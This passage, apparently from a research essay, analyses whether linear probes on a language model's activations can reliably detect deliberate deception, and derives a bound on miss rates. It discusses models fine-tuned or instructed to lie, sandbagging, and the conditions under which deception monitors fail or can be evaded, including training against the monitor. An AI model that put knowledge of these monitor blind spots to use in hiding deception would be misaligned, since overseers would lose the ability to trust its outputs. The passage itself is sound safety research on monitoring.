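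The repair also works when the fit isn't exact. Because (0, 1) = (0, 0) + (1, 1) − (1, 0), every linear readout satisfies

s(0, 1) = s(0, 0) + s(1, 1) − s(1, 0).

If each score on the right is within e of its correct value, the score on the left is within 3e of 0. The condition therefore holds with d = 3e, and a training error below 1/6 puts all four groups on the correct side of 1/2.

A readout can classify every training case correctly and still misclassify the missing group. For example, 0.4 + 0.2t + 0.4p gives 0.4, 1.0 and 0.6 on the three training groups, which are all correct at a threshold of 1/2. But it gives 0.8 on the missing group, where the true bit is 0. A researcher who checks only classifications therefore needs both groups of rival trials.

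The calculation extends to real activations. Suppose a covered activation equals a weighted sum of training activations, with coefficients that add up to 1. If two readouts differ by at most g on each training activation, they differ on the covered activation by at most g times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Finding the coefficients requires the covered activation but no labels. If deception adds something to the activation that no training example contains, no such sum exists.

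### Restricting the readouts without deceptive examples

Adding labelled rival trials fixes the game, but someone monitoring a model that has never been caught deceiving may have no such trials. One alternative is to restrict the allowed readouts to exclude the wrong ones.

Probing an earlier layer might separate the two readings. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. They trained probes on Alice's prompts and noted that such probes could learn to track either the correct answer or the model's output. On Bob's prompts, middle-layer probes usually still tracked the correct answer, while later-layer probes sometimes followed the output. The researchers therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe came close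 to its best performance on Alice's prompts. Their best method, trained on Alice's easy questions, had an AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard ones. For comparison, last-layer probes that followed Bob's errors had an AUROC of 0.53, and probes trained and tested on Alice's hard questions reached 0.87.

In the secret-bit game, too, ally-fitted probes often read a stated bit perfectly in earlier layers and invert it in later ones. Relying on an earlier layer means assuming that it already represents the truth but doesn't yet represent the planned answer strongly enough to make the probe err. Jayabahu's inferred-bit task is a counterexample. In one Gemma run, the ally-fitted probe's AUROC was between 0.374 and 0.551 at every layer tested, although the mixed-fitted probe reached 1.000 at several of them.

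Another option is to require consistency between a statement and its negation, whose probabilities should add up to one. This needs few or no labels, but it identifies truth only if no other feature is consistent in the same way. The model's upcoming output can be, since a model that would affirm a statement would normally deny its negation. Mallen and colleagues found that methods based on this idea rarely followed the model's output when trained on Alice's easy prompts. But averaged over the datasets, these methods recovered only 54% of the gap between 0.53 and 0.87 on Bob's hard questions, compared with 75% for the best supervised method. When Mallen and colleagues trained on all the prompts, including Bob's, the share recovered fell to 15% for one method and 36% for the other.

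Choosing the readout whose direction has the greater effect on the model's answers assumes that the answers depend more on the truth direction than on its competitors, which is doubtful for a model that lies on purpose. On the instructed Gemma, Jayabahu pushed activations along each probe's direction at layer 32 and counted truthful answers to rivals when the true bit was 1. The share of truthful answers ranged from 16.1% to 92.9% along the ally-fitted direction but only from 36.5% to 52.4% along the mixed-fitted one, so choosing by effect would have selected the ally-fitted readout, the worse of the two at reading truth.

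### Adding data without the feared deception

Researchers could instead add harmless cases in which a model's output differs from what it represents as true, such as a game that requires wrong answers. These cases are easy to label, and they rule out a readout that only tracks the model's output. Researchers must still assume that real deception introduces no other feature that matches the truth in all the harmless cases but differs from it in the deceptive ones.

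The inferred-bit task shows how easily such a feature can appear. If every training question asks whether the first number is greater, a probe can fit the labels by reading which number is larger and ignoring the rule. When Jayabahu reversed the rule, such a probe's AUROC fell to exactly 0 at two layers. A probe trained on both rules didn't have this problem. After training on two question templates, it scored 0.93 to 0.98 on two others from layer 28 onwards. But those templates required the same calculation, so the result only weakly supports assuming that a probe trained on a harmless game would transfer to a real plot.

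Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, prove that varied datasets can identify concepts without a label for each example. They assume that each dataset selects for certain concepts, that the concepts are linear in some underlying space, and that the selection noise is normally distributed. Typically n + 2 datasets are enough to recover n concepts, up to their order, scale and offset. But for every pair of concepts, some dataset must select for the first and not the second. Separating truth from the prescribed answer therefore requires cases where the two differ. Those cases don't need labels, but someone still has to work out which recovered concept is truth.

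Unlabelled outputs from actual use can at least reveal that the condition fails. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, search for a second classifier, the critic, that agrees with the trained one on old data and disagrees with it as much as possible on new data. Apart from an allowance for sampling, their bound is

new error ≤ old error + (critic's disagreement on new data − its disagreement on old data).

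The bound assumes that the true labels disagree with the trained classifier no more than the critic does. It held in almost every case on image benchmarks. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) cautions that the bound's accuracy depends heavily on how well one estimates the disagreement. A weak search for critics would make the bound too low.

In the two-dimensional example, if the trained readout follows the prescribed answer, a critic that follows the truth agrees with it on all ally trials and disagrees on all rival trials, so the bound is 100%, which is correct. But if the trained readout follows the truth, a critic that follows the prescribed answer also gives a bound of 100%, although the true error is zero. The method detects the ambiguity but can't identify which reading is right. When deception is rare, the bound may be too low to reveal the ambiguity.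 If one output in a thousand is deceptive, a critic that disagrees with the readout on every deceptive output and no others adds only 0.1 percentage points to the bound.

Detecting unusual activations avoids the choice between readings. Mallen and colleagues recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy prompts, fitted a normal distribution to them, and flagged prompts that fell far from it. With supervised probes, this separated Bob's hard prompts from Alice's hard prompts with an average AUROC of about 0.94, without any examples of Bob's errors. A guarantee based on this method must assume that deception always makes the probe outputs unusual and that new honest tasks rarely do. The experiment tests this only in part, because the two groups of prompts also always contained different names. On questions about capital cities, fine-tuning had barely taught the models to answer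 differently for Bob, but the version with ordinary logistic regression probes still had an AUROC of 0.85, so it may have been responding partly to the name.

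## What the cases share, where they differ, and a complete statement

All the cases so far rely on a linear readout with fixed weights that keeps its meaning on new inputs. They differ in the concept they cover, the inputs they allow and the kind of error they limit.

| Case | Concept | Model and layer | Inputs | Error | Same readout for all inputs? | Labelled deception needed? | What follows for misses |
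|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature (Garg and colleagues) | All features the layer stores | Any layer that is wide enough | All with at most k active features | Worst case | Yes, one per feature | Yes, to find the readout | None if e is below 1/2 |
| Word pairs (Park and colleagues) | Concepts that swapping a word can change | LLaMA-2 7B, last layer | Texts with a next word to predict | No limit stated | Yes | No | Nothing, as deception has no word pair |
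| Average error (Lee and colleagues) | One named feature | One named model and layer | A stated distribution | Average | Yes | Yes | At most e divided by the base rate |
| Truth plus comparison | What the model holds true | One named model and layer | Answers that assert something | Error rates on lies | Yes | Only for testing | At most the sum of two error rates, for false assertions |
| 2025 deception probe | Instruction to be dishonest | Llama-3.3-70B, layer 22 | The tested settings | Test counts | Yes | Only for testing | A limit for the tested population |
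| New styles (Kumar) | False answers on instruction | Gemma 3, 1B to 27B, best layer of each | Factual questions in several styles | AUROC | Yes, but it needs varied training data | Yes | No useful limit |
| Kinds of deception (Natarajan and colleagues) | 16 kinds | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Ten datasets | AUROC | Matched readouts do better | To choose and test probes | No useful limit |
| Long conversations (Lampinen and colleagues) | Factual truth | Gemma 3 27B, one chosen layer | Questions before and after a conversation | Gap between scores | Yes, but it reverses | No | None |
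| Secret bit (Jayabahu) | The true bit | Several models, last layer | Allies and rivals | AUROC | Yes, if training includes rivals | Yes | No useful limit |
| Software agents (Zhang and colleagues) | Reports that the record contradicts | GLM-4.7-Flash, layer 27 | Office-style tasks under pressure | Test counts | Yes | Yes | Up to 91% at 1% of neutral turns flagged |

Only the claim about every feature rules out misses entirely, but it assumes an error limit that nobody has measured on a real language model. In the experiments on real models, researchers report counts, averages or rankings, which hold for the inputs they tested.

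None of the cases establishes what share of real deception its inputs cover, or gives a reason to expect that training will find the intended readout for deception that nobody has labelled. Strategic deception also has no reliable label, so the researchers used stand-ins, such as an instruction to lie or a report that contradicts the record.

Filling the gaps in one case with results from another is risky. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, an early method that gives each word a vector, solved 75% of the analogies in one test by simple arithmetic on the vectors, but fewer than 30% in a larger test. A complete statement therefore has to quantify each gap.

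### Why the statement allows some errors

One could instead require a detector to flag every deceptive output and pass every honest one. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that for some rules about what a language model may output, no filter can meet this kind of requirement.

They consider a model that can produce any finite string, and a policy, which is a fixed set of forbidden strings. A guard is a program that blocks or passes each string, and a perfect guard blocks exactly the forbidden ones. With a perfect guard, one could check any string by searching through prompts and random seeds until the model produces it, then running the guard on it. The search always ends because the model can produce every string, so a perfect guard would provide an algorithm for deciding whether any given string is forbidden. For some policies, such as a ban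 on every program that would perform a harmful action when run, no such algorithm exists, and every guard is wrong about infinitely many strings.

This theorem doesn't establish that deception is undetectable, because whether an output is deceptive depends on the conversation and the model as well as the string. Amer and colleagues add that one must specify the property and the class of computations before drawing that conclusion. The theorem also doesn't apply to a model whose outputs have a maximum length, because a guard could in principle store the finite list of forbidden strings.

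The theorem also does not imply that errors are common. For any probability distribution over outputs, some finite set of strings contains more than 99% of the probability. A guard that passes the permitted strings in this set and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden string through, and it blocks a permitted one less than 1% of the time.

Amer and colleagues recommend setting a tolerated error rate, under a stated distribution of use and a stated adversary, instead of requiring that a system never produce a certain kind of output. For deception, a more practical reason to do this is that no finite number of tests can establish a miss rate of zero.

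An error rate measured in ordinary use doesn't limit the error rate on inputs an adversary chooses. Suppose one output in 1,000 is deceptive in ordinary use and the detector misses 2% of these, or 2 in every 100,000 outputs. If an adversary is behind one output in 10,000 and gets a deceptive output past the detector half the time, that adds 5 more misses in every 100,000 outputs.

### The statement and its proof

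The following statement is new and combines parts of the cases above. None of the papers named here proves it in this form.

Take one model with fixed weights, one of its layers, and a description of how people, including any adversary, use the model. Let x be a conversation up to and including the output under examination. Let f be the feature the hypothesis covers, such as "the model asserts something it holds false", with a value of 1 or 0. Let S be the set of inputs on which the hypothesis is supposed to hold. Let s* be the intended readout and s the readout that training produced. Both are linear, and each has the same weights for every input.

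The statement makes four assumptions. Each share is a share of all deceptive outputs in use.

- Readability: |s*(x) − f(x)| ≤ e for every x in S, except on a share of at most h.
- Identification: |s(x) − s*(x)| ≤ a for every x in S, except on a share of at most i.
- Coverage: a share of at most c falls outside S.
- Label match: a share of at most l has f(x) = 0 even though the output is deceptive.

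The detector flags an output if s(x) is at least 1/2. If e + a is below 1/2, then

miss rate ≤ h + i + c + l.

This holds because a deceptive output in none of the four groups of exceptions lies in S, and f(x) is 1. The intended readout therefore scores it at least 1 − e, and the trained readout scores it at least 1 − e − a. Since e + a is below 1/2, the trained readout's score is above 1/2, so the detector flags the output. Every missed output is therefore in at least one of the groups, which together contain at most h + i + c + l of the deceptive outputs.

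Without the exceptions and the gap between the two readouts, this argument reduces to the threshold argument that Garg and colleagues use for e below 1/2. The proof doesn't require the exceptions to be independent. If some outputs fall into two groups, or if the detector flags some of the exceptions, the true miss rate is lower than the limit.

False alarms need a matching condition. Let h₀, i₀ and c₀ be the corresponding shares of honest outputs, and let l₀ be the share of honest outputs with f(x) = 1. An honest output in none of these groups scores at most e + a, which is below 1/2, so

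false-alarm rate ≤ h₀ + i₀ + c₀ + l₀.

Both limits must use the same two readouts, set S, and tolerances e and a. The honest shares usually need to be much smaller than the deceptive ones, because most outputs are honest.

Researchers have to define f and S before they look at any scores. Otherwise they could define S as the inputs on which the trained readout is right. The readability and identification exceptions could then be zero, but every miss would fall outside S, and c would be the unknown miss rate.

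The readability assumption is a compromise between bounding worst-case error and bounding average error. It limits the error on every input in S, apart from a small share of exceptions. A bound on the average error can limit that share. If the intended readout's mean squared error on deceptive outputs in S is at most v, Markov's inequality implies that its error exceeds e on at most a fraction v/e² of them. With e = 0.3, a v of at most 0.00009 is enough for an h of 0.1%.

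### A budget of 2%

Suppose e is 0.3 and a is 0.15. Deceptive outputs outside the exceptions then score at least 0.55, and honest ones score at most 0.45. Let h be 0.1%, i be 0.4%, c be 0.5% and l be 1%. The miss rate is then at most 2%. The table changes one term at a time.

| Change | e + a | Limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 2.0% |
| e falls from 0.3 to 0 | 0.15 | 2.0% |
| h falls from 0.1% to 0 | 0.45 | 1.9% |
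| a rises from 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.55 | No limit |
| i rises from 0.4% to 5% | 0.45 | 6.6% |
| c rises from 0.5% to 10% | 0.45 | 11.5% |
| l rises from 1% to 10% | 0.45 | 11.0% |

Once e + a is below 1/2, lowering e doesn't by itself reduce the limit, but it allows a larger gap a between the two readouts, so fewer outputs may count as identification exceptions. Even if the intended readout were perfect and training always found it, the limit would still be c + l, or 1.5%. If 10% of deception fell outside S, no improvement in linear accuracy could bring the limit below 11%.

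An l of 1% is optimistic for many of the labels in use. Suppose f is "someone instructed the model to lie". In Jayabahu's game, with equal numbers of honest and dishonest instructions, Llama would tell 14.6% of its lies without being instructed to lie. A perfect readout of the instruction would miss all of these, about seven times the total miss rate allowed. For a model that deceives for its own reasons, without being told to, l could be close to 100%.

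A broader label reduces l but may be harder to read. When Zhang and colleagues widened the target from falsification to include concealment and equivocation, the share of deceptive runs caught fell from 56.8% to 35.9%, with 2% of neutral turns flagged in both cases. The AUROC was still 0.943. In the budget, widening the label moves part of l into h or i.

Coverage can improve without a better readout if a program can recognise which inputs belong to S. The detector can then flag everything outside S, as Amer and colleagues' guard blocks everything outside its finite set. Inputs outside S cause no misses, so the limit on misses in the example falls from 2% to 1.5%. All honest outputs outside S become false alarms, but the limit on false alarms already includes them as c₀.

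This works only if the program recognises S reliably. For example, if S excludes the conversations that reverse a truth readout, the program would have to detect that a conversation has changed how the model represents its topic.

### What experiments can settle about each term

If researchers have labelled cases from S, they can measure readability by choosing a readout, keeping it fixed, and counting how often its error exceeds e on new cases. Supporting an h of 0.1% would take about 3,000 deceptive cases without a failure. If they test the trained readout itself, they don't need to know h and i separately, because the test directly measures how many covered cases the readout misses. They do need separate values for the parts of S that they can't test.

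An experiment can also refute readability at a given layer by finding a weighted average of deceptive activations that equals a weighted average of honest ones. As in the exclusive-or example, no linear readout can then classify all of those activations correctly.

The failure of one trained probe is much weaker evidence. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) tests probes on two insider-trading datasets and one sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) dataset. Probes trained on different data reached AUROCs of 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606. New probes trained on each target dataset reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, even though they could use only 100 directions in activation space. The failures therefore came largely from identification. But the new probes still fall far short of the readability in the budget. With an AUROC of 0.869, the sandbagging probe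 must miss at least 12% of deceptive cases at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Experiments can refute identification for a given training set. Jayabahu did this with two probes that were both perfect on new ally trials but disagreed on rival trials. Experiments can also rule out a particular wrong interpretation of what a probe detects. Kumar tested whether deception probes merely detect the model's uncertainty about its next word, measured by the entropy of its predictions. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between probe score and entropy was never stronger than 0.454, and removing the part of the signal related to entropy lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004.

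However, Kumar couldn't rule out that the probe for false answers detects the instruction to lie. Of the answers labelled deceptive, 29–41% may have been correct despite that instruction. For both the 4B and the 27B model, the probe separated these answers from honest ones about as well as it separated real lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998. Kumar suggests that the probe might detect an intention to deceive, but thinks it more likely that it responds to the prompt. If f is the instruction, the correct answers are honest outputs with f(x) = 1, so they count towards l₀ and cause false alarms. They can't be used to estimate l, which depends on lies told without the instruction.

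The possible wrong readings are unlimited, so ruling some out only makes a small i more plausible. Another reason for caution is that the readout found by training depends heavily on how the researcher phrases the contrast between honesty and dishonesty. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, training facts, layers and choices of tokens. The wording of the honest and dishonest instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the layer explained 2.7%, the training facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%.

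Coverage is harder to measure, because c is a share of deception that may go undetected. If a program can tell whether an output is in S, researchers can at least measure the share of all outputs outside S. Dividing this share by the base rate of deception gives an upper limit on c, since at worst every output outside S is deceptive. If one output in 1,000 is deceptive, c is at most 0.5% when no more than 5 outputs in a million fall outside S. Few sets narrow enough to test would meet this condition.

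Finding deception outside S proves that c is above zero but doesn't show how large it is. Lampinen and colleagues found that a different layer probably wouldn't bring their reversed conversations back into S. They had used those conversations to help choose the best layer for the readout, and the readout still reversed. The reversal appeared about a third of the way through the model, as soon as factual truth was reliably readable, and persisted through the later layers. For their readout, S therefore has to exclude affected topics in such conversations, and the deception that occurs there counts towards c. Unless researchers can tell which outputs are in S and find few outside it, they can only argue that a small c is plausible.

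To test the label match, people with a full record of what a model saw and did could look for deception in a random sample of outputs with f(x) = 0. If they found much more than the budget allows, this would refute an l of 1%. If they found little, an l of 1% would be plausible but, as with coverage, not confirmed, because they might have overlooked deception that left no trace in the record.

### Which networks the statement can cover

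The statement as given covers one frozen network, which is the easiest version to test because researchers can examine the same weights that people will use. Any further training produces a new network, and the old evidence may no longer apply. Jayabahu cites a study in which reinforcement learning lowered probes' average AUROC outside their training domain to 0.376 across four models, although the reinforcement learning never targeted the probes.

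A developer who often updates a model would prefer a statement about all networks that a named training process produces. Such a statement could be that, with probability at least 1 − q, a network from this process satisfies the four assumptions with the stated limits. Each network would need its own readout, because networks from different training runs may store the same feature along different directions. The procedure for collecting examples, choosing a layer and fitting the readout would stay the same. Averaged over training runs, the miss rate would be at most q + h + i + c + l.

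There is little evidence for any particular value of q. Jayabahu's three Gemma runs gave nearly identical results, but they all started from the same pretrained model, so they only cover the last stage of training. Even if all three runs counted as successes, we could only conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 63%.

Small changes to the training process can also matter. Two of Jayabahu's Llama models had the same starting point, task and code, and differed only in training step size and batch size. The ally-fitted probe ranked the truth backwards on one and mostly followed it on the other, while the mixed-fitted probe was perfect on both. A statement about a training process is therefore more believable if the probe's training data separate the competing readings.

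Results also vary between models in the same family. Kumar's role-play probes, tested on answers that contradict what the model seems to believe, had AUROCs of 0.797 for the 1B model, 0.854 for 4B, 0.433 for 12B and 0.222 for 27B. Someone who had tested only the 4B model would have expected the probe to work on the 27B model, where it ranks most pairs in the wrong order.

The family doesn't provide a rule for choosing the layer either. For false answers, Kumar estimated that the best layer was 50%, 18%, 65% and 42% of the way through the four models, from smallest to largest. The estimates were also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from layer 9 to layer 61 in the 62-layer 27B model.

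Some findings carry over between models. When Natarajan and colleagues repeated their analysis on Llama-3.3-70B, the wording of the instructions explained 71.0% of the variation, almost the same as on Gemma. But this finding is about what affects probes, and it doesn't imply that a probe will work on another model.

A theory of when training produces linear features would be a better basis for a statement about a whole process. Lee and colleagues describe a finding that might contribute to such a theory. Researchers found linear readouts that recover relations between things that often appear together in the training data, such as countries and their capitals, but not between things that rarely do, such as companies and their chief executives. If deception followed a similar rule, one could check the training data instead of testing every new network. However, Lee and colleagues consider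 it an open problem why some features become linear in some models and layers and not in others.

The description of the process also has to include what the training rewards, since training a model against its own monitor can make the assumption false.

The broadest version, which covers all neural networks, is false. One can build a network whose named layer stores only two numbers, one for the model's belief and one for its answer. As shown earlier, no linear readout of them separates lies from honest answers. Cryptographic results that Amer and colleagues cite for filters also rule out a universal guarantee of efficient detection, even when an exact filter exists.
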